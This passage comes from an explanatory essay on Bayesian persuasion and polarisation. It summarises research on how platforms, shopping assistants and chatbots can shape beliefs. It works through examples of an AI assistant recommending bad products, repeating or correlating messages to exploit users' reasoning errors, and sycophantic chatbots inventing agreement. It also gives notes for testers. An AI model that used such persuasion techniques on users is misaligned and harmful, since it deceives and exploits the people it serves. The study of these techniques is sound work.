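"Polarisation" here refers to what people consume, and users can gain from curation overall. An algorithm can produce a bubble merely by giving people with different tastes what they like, so a bubble in this model is not evidence of manipulation.

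### When disagreement earns more clicks

A platform that maximises clicks may even gain by showing users news that contradicts their views. *Breaking echo chambers with personalized news* (Wu, 2022) studies a platform that knows which way a user leans and picks a headline for her. The user knows how the platform picks headlines. She wants to vote for the more competent of two parties and initially thinks there is an 80% chance that this is the left-leaning one. Reading an article takes time or money, so she clicks only if it might usefully change her vote.

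In Wu's main example, half of the news outlets are biased to the left and half to the right. An outlet always praises its own side's party when that party is more competent. When the other party is more competent, the outlet praises it only a quarter of the time. The headline shows which party the article praises, but the user has to click to find out which outlet published it. If the outlet has praised the party it is biased against, the user knows that this party is more competent.

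Suppose the platform shows a left-leaning user a headline that praises the left. She will vote for the left whichever outlet wrote the article, so she gains nothing by clicking. A headline that praises the right could change her vote. There is a 20% chance that the right-leaning party is more competent, and if it is, one in five articles praising it come from left-biased outlets. Clicking therefore gives her a 4% chance of finding an article that correctly changes her vote. This raises her chance of voting for the better party from 80% to 84%, so she clicks if it takes little enough effort. By the same reasoning, the platform shows right-leaning users headlines that praise the left.

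Wu proves a more general version of this result. Its main condition is that the strongest articles for a party are better at winning votes for it than the weakest articles against it. Personalisation particularly helps users with minority views, because a platform that had to show everyone the same headline would choose one that suited the majority.

The result reverses when users subscribe to an outlet. If the left-leaning user subscribes to a left-biased outlet, she votes correctly 85% of the time, because any praise for the right is proof that she should switch. A right-biased outlet leaves her at 80%, because although it sometimes proves that the left is better, she would have voted for the left anyway. A rational subscriber therefore picks an outlet that shares her bias. Wu cites a 2016 study by Flaxman and colleagues in which opposing views made up about 18% of the political news that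 people read through Google News, compared with 2.5% when they went directly to news sites. This fits both predictions, although Google News users may also differ from other readers.

Wu also considers a platform that knows which party is better. If clicking isn't worthwhile for a user given her current belief, the platform can use Bayesian persuasion to make her less certain. It always shows a left-leaning user a headline praising the right when the right is better, and sometimes when it isn't. The headline makes her just uncertain enough to click. She clicks more often but is no better or worse off on average, like the shopper whose assistant recommends some bad products.

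None of this is manipulation in a strong sense, because the user knows the policy and isn't worse off because of it. But she reads news only to vote well. If she clicked because she enjoyed agreement, a platform could get more clicks by showing her news she agrees with.

### How often informed users can reach opposite certainties

What people read doesn't settle what they believe. A platform can send any two users entirely different messages, but if they share a prior and each understands her own messages, they will rarely become nearly certain of opposite things. Burdzy and Pitman (2019), in *Bounds on the probability of radically different opinions*, give a short proof. For two users called Alice and Bob, it runs as follows:

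1. In the cases where Alice is at least 99% sure of something, she is wrong at most 1% of the time. The same is true of Bob.
2. If Alice is at least 99% sure that a claim is true and Bob is at least 99% sure that it is false, one of them is wrong.
3. The chance of this happening is therefore at most the chance that Alice is nearly certain and wrong, plus the same chance for Bob. The total is at most 1% + 1% = 2%.

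The limit applies however the platform coordinates its messages to the two users. It is looser when their convictions are weaker. For example, Alice and Bob can each be 90% sure of opposite conclusions up to 20% of the time.

There is also an exact formula for the gap between their probabilities. For any δ below one half:

largest possible chance that their probabilities differ by at least 1 − δ = 2δ ÷ (1 + δ)

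For a gap of 0.9 or more, δ is 0.1 and the limit is about 18.2%. Burdzy and Pitman prove the formula for users who each have only two possible posteriors. Cichomski and Petrov (2022), in *A combinatorial proof of the Burdzy–Pitman conjecture*, credit the general proof to Burdzy and Pal, and prove that the limit for this gap falls only to 18% if the two users' information is independent.

A platform can reach the 18% limit deliberately. Suppose Alice and Bob both start out 82% confident in a claim. If the claim is true, the platform tells both of them so. If it is false, the platform tells one of them, chosen at random, that it is false and tells the other that it is true. Hearing "true" makes a user 90% confident in the claim, and hearing "false" makes a user certain that it is false. So whenever the claim is false, which is 18% of the time, one user ends up at 90% and the other at 0%. Even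 this policy can't lower either user's expected utility, because I. J. Good's theorem applies to each of them. They would also agree at once if they compared messages.

Burdzy and Pitman show that the average gap between two users' beliefs can't exceed 2p(1 − p), where p is their shared prior. This bound is at most one half. A platform reaches it by telling one user the whole truth and the other nothing, so slanting the news in opposite directions can't produce a larger average gap.

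The same reasoning limits polarisation in a large population. If half of the users are 99% sure that a claim is true and the other half are 99% sure that it is false, half of them are confidently wrong. Each user is confidently wrong at most 1% of the time, so this split can occur on at most 2% of questions. These percentages are probabilities under the users' shared prior, so they match real frequencies only if that prior is accurate. If it is, a population that repeatedly splits this way cannot consist of informed Bayesian users.

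### When users start from different beliefs

Users with different priors can disagree more strongly and more often than users who share one. Suppose Alice starts out 90% confident in a claim and Bob 10% confident. The bound on false certainty from the earlier discussion of Bayesian persuasion allows a policy they both know to leave them 99% sure of opposite conclusions about 9% of the time. If they start at 99% and 1%, they already disagree this much before the platform does anything.

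But if two people differ only in their priors about a claim, the same evidence can't push them in opposite directions. If Alice and Bob agree that some evidence has a likelihood ratio of 9 in favour of the claim, it moves Alice from 90% to 99% and Bob from 10% to 50%. For one to become more confident and the other less, they have to disagree about whether the evidence supports the claim.

In *Belief polarization is not always irrational*, Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014) show how people who follow Bayes' rule can polarise. They imagine two spectators who look at an unfinished chess game between Smith and Jones and agree that white is winning. One believes Smith is playing white and concludes that Smith is the stronger player. The other believes Smith is playing black and concludes that Jones is stronger.

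Jern and colleagues apply the idea to a well-known 1979 experiment by Lord, Ross and Lepper. Supporters and opponents of the death penalty read about two invented studies, one finding that it deters crime and one finding that it doesn't. Both groups became more convinced of what they already believed, and many psychologists took this as proof of irrationality. But suppose that researchers' expectations influence their results, so that the chance of a study finding deterrence is as follows:

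| | Most experts believe it deters | Most experts believe it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| It does deter | 90% | 50% |
| It doesn't deter | 50% | 10% |

When the experts are right, studies mostly agree, and the probability that one study finds deterrence and the next finds none is 0.9 × 0.1 = 9%. When the experts are wrong, that probability is 0.5 × 0.5 = 25%. Conflicting studies are therefore evidence that the experts are wrong.

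Alice thinks there is an 80% chance that the death penalty deters crime and an 80% chance that most experts believe it doesn't. For her, evidence that the experts are wrong is mostly evidence of deterrence, so the two studies raise her confidence from 80% to 88%. Bob has the opposite beliefs on both points, and his confidence that the death penalty deters crime falls from 20% to 12%. Jern and colleagues claim only that the 1979 experiment can't rule out this kind of reasoning, not that the participants used it.

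The effect also occurs without carefully chosen probabilities. Jern and colleagues simulated three situations in which a background belief affects what the evidence means, and set the probabilities at random. Between 5% and 12% of the simulated pairs of people moved further apart in their beliefs after seeing the same evidence.

They also tested whether real people's background beliefs matter in this way. They showed 417 people a chart of how common four invented diseases were, two in each of two classes. Participants judged which class a patient's disease belonged to, then saw two contradictory test results. In one condition, one result named the most common disease in the more likely class, and the other named a rare disease in the other class. A Bayesian would think the result naming the rare disease was probably an error and grow more confident in her first judgment. In the control condition,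 the results named only the classes, not specific diseases, which should leave her confidence unchanged.

When the experimenters first asked which test was more likely to be right, 43% of participants in the former condition became more confident, compared with 22% in the control condition. Without this question, the conditions still differed significantly, but the most common response in the former condition was to become less confident. So background beliefs influenced people in the direction that Bayes' rule predicts, although many individuals didn't follow the rule.

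A platform could therefore drive users apart by showing everyone the same balanced pair of studies, but only if they think the studies are a fair sample. Suppose the platform always looks for one study on each side and can always find them. Users who knew this would expect a conflicting pair whether or not the experts were right, so they would learn nothing from it, and Alice and Bob would stay at 80% and 20%. If Alice and Bob instead mistake the platform's policy of balance for a real conflict in the research, they polarise. The platform may have meant only to be fair, but it still influences them in a way they would reject if they knew about it.

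The 2% limit also holds for users with different background beliefs, if they acquired those beliefs by starting from a shared prior and correctly interpreting different evidence. The limit covers everything users have ever learned, so only beliefs that come from somewhere else can break it.

### When users misjudge their sources

A platform can polarise users far more reliably if they don't realise that it selects content to suit them. Suppose two users start out 50% confident in some claim, and the platform guesses from their contacts that one leans towards the truth and the other towards the falsehood. Each day it has two true news items and shows each user one, choosing one that fits her supposed leaning whenever it can.

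With the same probabilities as in the earlier shopping example, the user on the side of the truth sees items supporting it 84% of the time, and the other user sees items supporting the falsehood 64% of the time. If both users are naive, about 96% of pairs are at least 99% sure of opposite conclusions after 100 days, compared with at most 2% if both are informed. The same mistake about selection also led naive users to opposite conclusions in the chatbot simulations.

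Whether the platform has manipulated these users depends partly on why they read the news. If a user knows that the platform picks items to please her and reads them for enjoyment, the platform is serving her taste. If she reads to find out what is true, the platform misleads her by a method she would reject, even though every item is true and the platform may aim only to keep her happy. The same method gives accurate beliefs to a user whose leaning is correct, so a tester has to check users who lean each way to detect the harm.

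*Simple changes to content curation algorithms affect the beliefs people form* describes a preregistered, two-wave experiment with real people that changed the metrics an algorithm used to select content. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Social media algorithms shape the beliefs people form* (2026), such changes can affect what people believe, how accurate their beliefs are and how much they agree. These effects alone don't show whether the participants were Bayesian, since curation changes the information any user receives. Lorenz-Spreen, one of the researchers, adds that an algorithm that improves discussion is of little use if people leave the platform.

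### Echo chambers without a platform

Madsen, Bailey and Pilditch (2018), in *Large networks of rational agents form persistent echo chambers*, argue that polarisation doesn't require errors in reasoning. In their main simulations, 1,000 users try to estimate a quantity whose true value is 0.5. Each user starts with the average of five noisy measurements, then repeatedly looks at other users' estimates. She accepts only those close enough to her own, and trusts these completely. The range she accepts narrows as she becomes more certain, so she stops listening to some users she used to listen to.

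Users' estimates tend to move towards the true value, but some users become certain of a wrong one. Giving users access to more people makes this worse, because even someone with an extreme view can then find enough others who share it. When Madsen and colleagues made 20% of the population users who seek out disagreement, the similarity of connected users' beliefs fell by only about 2%, and it didn't fall at all if the other users were very selective. Broadcasting the true value to all users every 5, 10 or 20 steps reduced the number of extreme beliefs but didn't eliminate them. The broadcasts worked best early on, before users had become confident.

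The limit on disagreement suggests that the users Madsen and colleagues call error-free Bayesians do make errors. The users all take measurements from the same distribution and report their estimates honestly. If they also interpreted one another's reports correctly, they would rarely become certain of incompatible values, whomever they listened to. In the simulations, users treat each report as new evidence, even though it may largely repeat what the same group has already told them. The updating formula also differs from Bayes' rule, which divides by the probability the user herself assigned to the evidence. The program instead calculates this probability from the true distribution, which she doesn't know.

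Refusing to listen to distant opinions is easier to defend. Madsen and colleagues point out that someone who is sure that London is the capital of the UK has no reason to read theories that it is Paris. Looking for evidence takes time and attention, so a rational user may stop doing it on a question she considers settled. But if she remembers that she has heard only from people who agree with her, she won't take their agreement as strong confirmation.

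Madsen and colleagues conclude that the people who design social networks share responsibility for echo chambers. The simulations support this only indirectly, because they contain no platform that selects content or profits from the result. The users cut themselves off without being manipulated. A platform that suggested like-minded contacts could produce the same pattern, and a tester who looked only at the final beliefs couldn't tell whether the platform or the users had done the selecting.

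## Are users who break Bayes' rule easier to manipulate?

Users who break Bayes' rule can be easier or harder to manipulate than a Bayesian user, depending on which error they make and what the sender wants. A sender can't influence a user who ignores every message, but can convince a user who believes every message of anything. *Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (de Clippel and Zhang, 2020) works out what a sender can gain from many kinds of user between these extremes.

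### Distorted updating

In de Clippel and Zhang's model, users know the sender's disclosure policy but draw the wrong conclusion from its messages. The error is systematic because a fixed function, called a distortion, turns the posterior a Bayesian would have into the user's actual posterior. Two of de Clippel and Zhang's examples are errors that psychologists have studied for decades.

A conservative user moves only part of the way from her prior to the correct posterior:

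user's posterior = w × prior + (1 − w) × Bayesian posterior

A user with base-rate neglect gives her prior too little weight:

user's posterior odds = (prior odds)^α × likelihood ratio, with α between 0 and 1

The first formula gives Bayes' rule when w is 0, and a user who never updates when w is 1. The second gives Bayes' rule when α is 1, and a user who ignores her prior when α is 0. With base-rate neglect, even a message that carries no evidence can change the user's confidence. If her prior is 30% and α is 0.5, a message with a likelihood ratio of 1 raises her confidence to 40%.

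An error counts as a distortion in this sense if the user's belief after a message depends only on her prior and the message's relative probabilities across possible states of the world, not on what else the sender might have said. Some kinds of wishful thinking qualify, and so does having a different prior from the sender's but updating by Bayes' rule. Correlation neglect doesn't qualify, because splitting the same information into more messages changes what the user believes.

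The sender's problem is still easy to solve for these users. Their posteriors may not average to their prior, but the posteriors a Bayesian would form from the same messages must. The sender can therefore use the distortion to predict what the user will do at each Bayesian posterior, plot its payoff against that posterior, and find the concave closure as it would for a Bayesian user.

### The shopping example again

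As before, the shopper starts out 30% confident that the product is good and buys at 50% confidence. She gains $100 if she buys a good product and loses $100 if she buys a bad one. Suppose she buys only when the Bayesian posterior is at least t. Under its best policy, the assistant then makes a sale with probability 0.3 ÷ t, for t between 30% and 100%.

A conservative shopper who puts half her weight on the prior buys when 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × t is at least 0.5. The lowest t that meets this condition is 70%, so sales are 0.3 ÷ 0.7, or about 43%.

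If she neglects base rates with α = 0.5, she treats her prior odds of 3 to 7 (0.43) as if they were 0.65. A recommendation with a likelihood ratio of 1.53 is then enough to persuade her. The assistant can recommend every good product and 1 ÷ 1.53, or 65%, of the bad ones, so sales are 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.65, or about 76%.

| Shopper | Bayesian posterior at which she buys | Bad products recommended | Sales | Her average gain per product |
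|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | 50% | 43% | 60% | $0 |
| Conservative, half her weight on the prior | 70% | 18% | 43% | $17 |
| Base-rate neglect, α = 0.5 | 40% | 65% | 76% | −$16 |
| Ignores her prior | 30% | 100% | 100% | −$40 |
| Never updates | never | any share | 0% | $0 |

The conservative shopper does better than the Bayesian one because the assistant has to give her stronger evidence. De Clippel and Zhang find the same effect in a model of a firm selling to a consumer with a bias against its product. A moderate bias can even give the consumer the full benefit of the information. In the shopping example, this happens when the shopper puts 5/7 of her weight on the prior. The assistant then has to recommend only good products, and she gains $30 per product. If she puts any more weight on the prior, even proof that a product is good leaves her belief that it is good below 50%, so she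 never buys and gains nothing.

Base-rate neglect costs the shopper $16 per product on average, even though she knows the assistant's policy. I. J. Good's theorem that free information can't hurt on average doesn't apply to her, because it assumes that she uses the information correctly.

One user's errors can also affect what other users hear. Suppose half of the shoppers are Bayesian and half are conservative, and the assistant can't tell which is which. The policy designed for Bayesians would sell to 60% of them and to none of the conservatives, or 30% overall. The policy designed for conservatives would sell to 43% of each group, so the assistant chooses it. The Bayesians also gain $17 per product under this policy, but they would lose that gain if the assistant learned to tell the groups apart.

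Even the possibility of errors can help the shopper. De Clippel and Zhang consider a cautious sender who knows only that the user's belief will be within some distance of the correct one. The sender wants a policy that works in the worst case. If the distance is 5 percentage points, the assistant must aim for a posterior of 55%. Sales then fall from 60% to about 55%, and a Bayesian shopper gains about $5 per product.

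### Overreacting to evidence

A user can also overreact to evidence. If the shopper squares every likelihood ratio, a recommendation needs a ratio of only 1.53 to persuade her, so sales are 76%. Both figures are the same as under base-rate neglect with α at 0.5.

With more than two kinds of product, however, overreaction can change the form of the best policy. *Inertial Updating* (Dominiak, Kovach and Tserenjigmid, 2023) finds that distorting the prior leaves this form essentially unchanged, but distorting the likelihoods can change it. In an example adapted from the paper, one product in seven is good and gains the user $100 if she buys it, three are mediocre and lose her $50, and three are bad and lose her $100. If she is Bayesian, the assistant's best policy is to recommend all the good products, two-thirds of the mediocre ones and none of the bad ones, and she buys 43% of the time. If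 she squares the likelihoods, the assistant also recommends a third of the bad products, and sales rise to 57%. She treats the one-in-three chance that a bad product is recommended as one in nine, so the assistant gains by spreading its misleading recommendations across both mediocre and bad products.

Some distortions also make extra messages useful to a sender. With a Bayesian user, the sender needs only one message for each option it wants her to choose. De Clippel and Zhang show that this may not be enough with a non-Bayesian user when there are three or more states. Two different messages might each persuade her to buy, while a single message replacing both would not. A tester who allowed the AI system only the messages "buy" and "don't buy" could therefore underestimate how well it can manipulate her.

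### Why there is no general ranking

If a sender has only one message and cares only about what the user chooses, it never gains from her being more conservative, because it can produce the same spread of beliefs in a Bayesian user. But conservatism can help a sender that also cares about whether the choice turns out well.

De Clippel and Zhang give the example of Abe, who gathers information for a manager about a new venture that is equally likely to succeed or fail. Abe wants to run the venture if it will succeed, but failure would cost him twice what success would earn him. The manager cancels the venture if its prospects look poor, and gives it to Abe's colleague Bob if she becomes more than 80% confident that it will succeed. So Abe wants to leave her exactly 80% confident.

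If she is Bayesian, Abe has to report favourably on enough failing ventures that she doesn't become too confident and give the venture to Bob. She gives Abe the venture 62.5% of the time, one in five of these ventures fails, and his expected payoff is 0.25. If she puts a tenth of her weight on the prior, Abe can give her better information without losing the venture to Bob. She then gives Abe the venture 60% of the time, one in six of these ventures fails, and his expected payoff rises to 0.30.

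De Clippel and Zhang prove that this kind of reversal is always possible for a large class of errors called one-to-one distortions, which never turn two different Bayesian posteriors into the same belief. If Ann and Beth have different distortions of this kind, a sender gains more from Ann in some persuasion problem and more from Beth in another. Bayes' rule is itself a one-to-one distortion (it changes nothing), so a Bayesian user is neither the easiest nor the hardest target in general.

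The proof constructs a problem in which the user takes some option only if she holds one exact belief. Say Ann is Bayesian and Beth is conservative, with half her weight on the prior, and each takes the option only when exactly 50% confident that a product is good. Ann is at 50% when the true chance is 50%, but Beth is at 50% when the true chance is 70%. Now compare two senders:

- One gains 1 if the user takes the option and the product is good, and loses 1.5 if it is bad. It expects 0.7 − 0.3 × 1.5 = 0.25 when Beth takes the option, but would lose 0.25 on average with Ann.
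- The other gains 1 if the product is bad and loses 0.7 if it is good. It expects 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.15 with Ann, but would lose 0.19 on average with Beth.

These problems are contrived, and the theorem doesn't rule out ranking users for a particular goal, such as earning commission. The theorem also doesn't cover a user who never updates, because her distortion turns every posterior into the prior. No sender can gain more from her than from a Bayesian, since the sender could get the same result from the Bayesian by saying nothing.

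### Users who choose noisily

A user may have correct beliefs and still choose badly. Feng, Ho and Tang (2023), in *Rationality-Robust Information Design*, study a user who updates by Bayes' rule but whose choices follow a pattern called quantal response, in which better options are only more likely to win. For a shopper deciding whether to buy:

chance of buying = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−β × expected gain from buying))

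When β is 0, the shopper chooses at random, and as β grows she comes closer to always picking the better option. If β is 0.04 per dollar and the assistant says nothing, her expected loss from buying is $40, and she buys 17% of the time. She buys about 2% of the time even when she is certain the product is bad.

The policy designed for a perfectly rational shopper produces sales of only 31% here, because it leaves her indifferent, and an indifferent noisy shopper buys only half the time. If the assistant instead recommends only about 19% of bad products, its recommendations become 69% reliable and sales rise to 37%. Feng and colleagues prove that, when the sender cares only about which of two options the user chooses, its best policy reveals more to a less rational user.

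They also show that such a sender can always get at least half of the best possible payoff without knowing how noisy the user is. It can do this with a policy designed for a rational user, which recommends the better products without distinguishing between them but tells the user exactly how bad each of the others is. The detail about bad products would make no difference to a rational user, who won't buy them anyway. A noisy user sometimes buys them, and the detail leads to a few extra purchases of the nearly acceptable ones, which outweigh the lost purchases of the worst. If the sender's payoff also depends on the true state, no single policy can guarantee any fixed share of the best payoff at every noise level.

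When users are noisy, a tester needs a baseline to measure the assistant's effect. The noisy shopper buys 37% of the time under the assistant's best policy, but she would have bought 17% of the time anyway, so the assistant raised her purchase rate by only 20 percentage points.

### Revealing information in stages

Spreading information over several messages doesn't help a sender persuade a Bayesian user, but it can help with users who make errors. The clearest case is base-rate neglect. *Dynamic Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (Kobayashi, 2025) studies a sender with two messages and a user who treats her belief after the first as her prior for the second, so she underweights her prior twice. With α at 0.5, a first message containing no information raises the shopper's confidence from 30% to 40%. She then underweights this new prior too, so the second message can be weaker than a single message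 would have to be. The assistant can now recommend 81% of bad products, and sales rise from 76% to 87%. By the same calculation, five messages would bring sales to 98%, although the first four contain no information.

The overreacting shopper who squares likelihood ratios also buys 76% of the time after one message, but further messages don't change this. She reaches the same belief whether she gets the evidence in pieces or all at once, and Kobayashi proves that splitting up the evidence never matters for users like her. A single-message test therefore can't distinguish her from the other shopper, who is far more vulnerable in a long conversation.

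*Sequential Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (Azrieli and Das, 2025) shows that persuading in stages also helps against conservative users. When the assistant declines to recommend a product under its best single-message policy, a Bayesian shopper knows the product is bad. A conservative shopper who puts half her weight on the prior still gives it a 15% chance of being good. The assistant can then try a second test, which all good products and 3% of bad ones pass. This raises sales only from 42.9% to 44.6%, but Azrieli and Das prove that a second stage can always produce some gain of this kind when the user has two options and initially prefers the one the assistant doesn't want.

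With several messages, a conservative user can even give the sender a higher average reward than a Bayesian one. Suppose the reward is the user's confidence in a claim, which starts at 50%. A Bayesian user's confidence will average 50% under any policy. If a conservative user puts half her weight on the prior at each update, the sender can reveal the truth once when the claim is false and twice when it is true. Her confidence then ends at 25% if the claim is false and 87.5% if it is true, which averages to 56%. The second message raises her confidence further because the first moved her only halfway to certainty.

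Kobayashi gives an example in which having two stages harms a sender facing a conservative user. This is consistent with Azrieli and Das because Kobayashi's sender must begin with a particular weak test, while their sender plans every stage.

The results also depend on which belief the user updates from. Azrieli and Das mainly study a user who adopts each new belief as her starting point for the next message. If she instead works out the correct posterior from all the messages and then moves only part of the way towards it from her original prior, staging has no effect. So anyone building a conservative simulated user for long conversations has to specify which belief the user updates from, as well as the strength of the bias.

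### Is the ideal Bayesian an upper bound on human robustness?

Some users who break Bayes' rule do better than ideal Bayesian users on the measure that Chandra and colleagues use, which is how often a user becomes 99% sure of a falsehood. Chandra and colleagues say, however, that people can't be expected to withstand sycophantic chatbots better than their ideal Bayesian users do. The Decoder, a technology news site, took this to mean that we should expect real people to do worse.

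Overreacting to evidence makes a user more likely to become falsely certain, even with an impartial chatbot that the user rightly trusts. In the simulation, such a chatbot's reports favour the falsehood 40% of the time. A Bayesian becomes falsely certain after receiving 12 more reports for the falsehood than for the truth, which has a (0.4 ÷ 0.6)^12, or 0.8%, chance of ever happening. A user who overreacts, by squaring each likelihood ratio, needs only six more and becomes falsely certain 9% of the time. One who underreacts, by taking the square root of each ratio, needs 23 more, which happens in about 0.009% of conversations. The underreacting user also learns the truth more slowly, taking about 115 rounds on average to become 99% sure of it, compared with 60 for the Bayesian.

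Conservatism can rule out false certainty. A user who always gives her original 50% belief more than 2% of the weight can never become 99% sure of anything, whatever the chatbot reports. This protection disappears if she instead treats each new belief as her starting point.

The claim that users who break Bayes' rule are easier to manipulate is weakest when they are compared with naive Bayesians. When the chatbot invents agreement in every round, half of the naive Bayesians become certain of the falsehood. A user who ignores the chatbot stays at 50% confidence and has more accurate beliefs on average.

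A version of the claim is true under four conditions:

- The measure is the user's average welfare by her own goals, or the average accuracy of her beliefs, rather than how often she becomes falsely certain.
- The Bayesian has an accurate prior and correctly understands how the sender selects messages.
- The sender uses the same policy whichever user it faces.
- The users receive the same messages, whatever they say in reply.

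Under these conditions, the Bayesian picks the best available option after every message, so no other user can do better on average. The shopping example shows why the sender's policy has to stay the same. The conservative shopper gains $17 per product only because the assistant gives her better information. A Bayesian who received the same recommendations would also gain $17.

In the simulations by Chandra and colleagues, the third condition holds because the chatbot's strategy doesn't depend on how the user updates. The fourth fails because a sycophantic chatbot responds to the opinion the user voices, and users with different beliefs voice different opinions. Their informed user isn't ideal either, because she chooses which opinion to voice at random, weighted by her beliefs, when she could voice one she doubts to test whether the chatbot still agrees.

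Chandra and colleagues also draw a more modest conclusion, that we shouldn't be surprised if humans are vulnerable when an ideal Bayesian is. This is reasonable, but predicting that people will do worse than the Bayesian requires knowing which errors they make. Chandra and colleagues cite studies of real users which suggest that some people become more sceptical of a chatbot when they notice it is sycophantic, while others consider its flattery valid or even desirable.

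## What do repetition and framing add to a sender's power?

Repetition and framing can change beliefs without adding evidence, so neither should affect a Bayesian user who recognises them. But if a user counts copies of a message as new evidence, a sender with enough messages can make her believe almost anything. The effect of framing is harder to quantify, but one model treats it as a change in the user's prior, which the sender can then exploit through its disclosure policy.

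### Counting copies as evidence

Suppose a shopper thinks there is a 30% chance that a product is good, then reads a favourable report with a likelihood ratio of 1.5. Her confidence rises to 39%. A shopping assistant then shows her the same report repeatedly, each time under a different name. If she is Bayesian and recognises the copies, she stays at 39%. If she has correlation neglect, she multiplies her odds by 1.5 each time, and reaches 76% after reading the report five times and 96% after ten.

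The assistant can do even better by choosing evidence suited to copying. *Persuasion with Correlation Neglect* (Levy, Moreno de Barreda and Razin, 2022) works through an example that fits the shopping case, in which the shopper buys at 50% confidence. She knows how reliable each recommendation is but mistakes the copies for independent recommendations. To move from 3:7 odds to even odds, she needs a total likelihood ratio of 7/3, all of which a single recommendation would have to supply. With five copies, each needs a ratio of only 1.18, so the assistant can recommend 84% of bad products along with all the good ones.

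| Copies of each recommendation | Bad products recommended | Sales | Shopper's average gain per product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43% | 60% | $0 |
| 2 | 65% | 76% | −$16 |
| 5 | 84% | 89% | −$29 |
| 10 | 92% | 94% | −$34 |

As the number of copies grows, sales approach 100% and the buyer's average loss approaches $40, the amount she would lose by buying everything. A Bayesian who recognised the five copies as copies would be only 34% confident and wouldn't buy.

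### Producing any belief the sender wants

Copies are enough for a sender that wants the user to hold the same belief whatever the truth is. Other senders want to mislead her whether a claim is true or false. For example, if a claim has a 50% chance of being true, a sender might want her confidence in it to be at most 1/3 if it is true and at least 2/3 if it is false.

With one message, the sender can fool the simulated user a third of the time, by sending a message that is correct with probability 2/3. Repeating a weaker message fools the user more often, but always less than half the time, because a message that makes the claim more credible must be more common when the claim is true than when it is false.

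The sender does better with messages that disagree. Suppose it sends three, each of which is correct with probability 2/3, so that each has a likelihood ratio of 2. It correlates them as follows:

- Half of the time, all three messages support the truth.
- The other half of the time, one message supports the truth and two support the falsehood.

Each message, taken alone, is still correct with probability 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/3 = 2/3, as the user believes. But when the messages disagree, she sees one more message for the falsehood than for the truth, so she gives the truth a probability of 1/3. The sender now fools her half of the time. The unanimous messages keep each source's accuracy at the level she expects.

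With more messages, each can be less reliable, and the sender needs fewer unanimous cases to maintain the record:

| Messages | How often each is correct | Split when the sender fools her | How often it fools her |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 67% | 1 for the truth, 2 against | 50% |
| 10 | 60% | 4 for, 6 against | 67% |
| 100 | 53% | 47 for, 53 against | 89% |

Levy and colleagues prove that a sender with enough messages can bring the user as close as it likes to any belief it chooses, and can choose a different belief for each possible state of the world. The probability of success approaches 1 as the number of messages grows. The proof uses messages that are almost uninformative. A user who thinks she has hundreds of independent messages draws a strong conclusion from an only slightly uneven split among them, and the sender can produce such a split nearly every time without spoiling any single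 source's record.

The bounds on what a sender can do to an informed Bayesian user therefore have no counterpart here. A user who knew how the three messages were correlated would learn the truth every time, because the truth matches all three when they agree and the minority message when they don't. A wrong prior alone doesn't leave a user this exposed. Levy and colleagues mention a similar example by Alonso and Câmara in which the user has a wrong prior but can't be fully manipulated.

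Levy and colleagues describe their analysis as a worst case. The sender commits to its policy, can send as many messages as it likes, and faces a user who doesn't suspect any correlation between them. An attentive user might also detect the manipulation. With the ten-message policy, all ten sources agree a third of the time, while independent sources would do so less than 1% of the time. She would have to compare the sources with one another to notice this, because checking each source's accuracy separately would reveal nothing wrong.

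### How people treat overlapping reports

Many people neglect correlation, but this depends on how hard the problem is. In *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, Enke and Zimmermann (2019) had participants estimate an unknown quantity from several reports. One group received independent reports. Another received overlapping reports, but correcting for the overlap would give the same estimate as the first group's reports. Enke and Zimmermann scored each participant's neglect, with 0 for a full correction and 1 for treating overlapping reports as independent.

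The median score was 0.68 with overlapping reports and 0.05 with independent ones. Raising the stakes nearly doubled average earnings but barely lowered the median for overlapping reports, to 0.65. In a simpler version of the task, the median fell to 0.00. Each of these groups had only 47 people, and individuals varied a lot. Most participants had the skills to do the calculation but approached it wrongly, and *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* reports that drawing their attention to the overlap had large effects on their beliefs. A simulated user who always counts every copy in full therefore overstates the effect of repetition in easy cases, such as ten identical reviews on one page. The overlap is harder to notice when ten articles all rely on one unnamed source.

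### Repetition through a network

A sender doesn't need to repeat a message that its audience will repeat. *Persuasion bias, social influence, and uni-dimensional opinions* (DeMarzo, Vayanos and Zwiebel, 2003) models people who discuss a question repeatedly without allowing for the repetition in what they hear. A person's influence on the group then depends on both how well connected she is and how accurate her information is.

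Brandts, Giritligil and Weber (2015), in *An experimental study of persuasion bias and social influence in networks*, illustrate the model with a group of four. Each person gets one equally reliable clue about an unknown number, so the best estimate is the average of the four clues. In every round, each person replaces her estimate with the average of her own and those of the people she listens to. The names here are invented:

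| Person | Listens to | Weight of her or his clue in the final consensus |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | Dev | 38% |
| Ben | Ana, Cleo | 7% |
| Cleo | Ana, Ben, Dev | 19% |
| Dev | Ana, Cleo | 36% |

Suppose Ana's clue is 100 and the other three are 0, so the best estimate is 25. Cleo hears everyone in the first round and arrives at 25. Nothing she hears later contains new information. But in the second round, Ana reports 50 and Ben and Dev each report 33, because all three have already averaged in Ana's clue. Cleo averages these with her own 25 and moves up to 35. The group eventually settles on 38.

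If a sender could plant one false clue in this group, it would have the most effect if given to Ana, more than five times the effect it would have with Ben. Dev is nearly as good a target. He has only two listeners, the same as Cleo, but one is Ana, who passes on what he says to everyone else.

Brandts and colleagues tested the model with groups of four people, who exchanged estimates for sixteen rounds and earned more for accurate ones. When everyone in the network had the same number of listeners, estimates moved towards giving all four clues equal weight. In the unequal network described here, estimates moved towards the weights the model predicted, and matched them closely once participants had some practice. Practice therefore didn't teach participants to correct for repetition, even though they could see the network throughout.

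DeMarzo and colleagues' model also predicts that people's opinions on many separate issues will end up on a single left–right spectrum. If so, knowing a person's opinion on one issue would help a sender guess that person's opinions on others.

### The illusory truth effect

Repetition also affects people who have no reason to think the copies come from separate sources. In a typical experiment on the illusory truth effect, participants read statements whose truth they are unlikely to know. Later they rate the truth of these statements mixed with new ones, and tend to rate the repeated ones as truer. The usual explanation is that people process familiar statements more easily and mistake this ease, called fluency, for a sign of truth.

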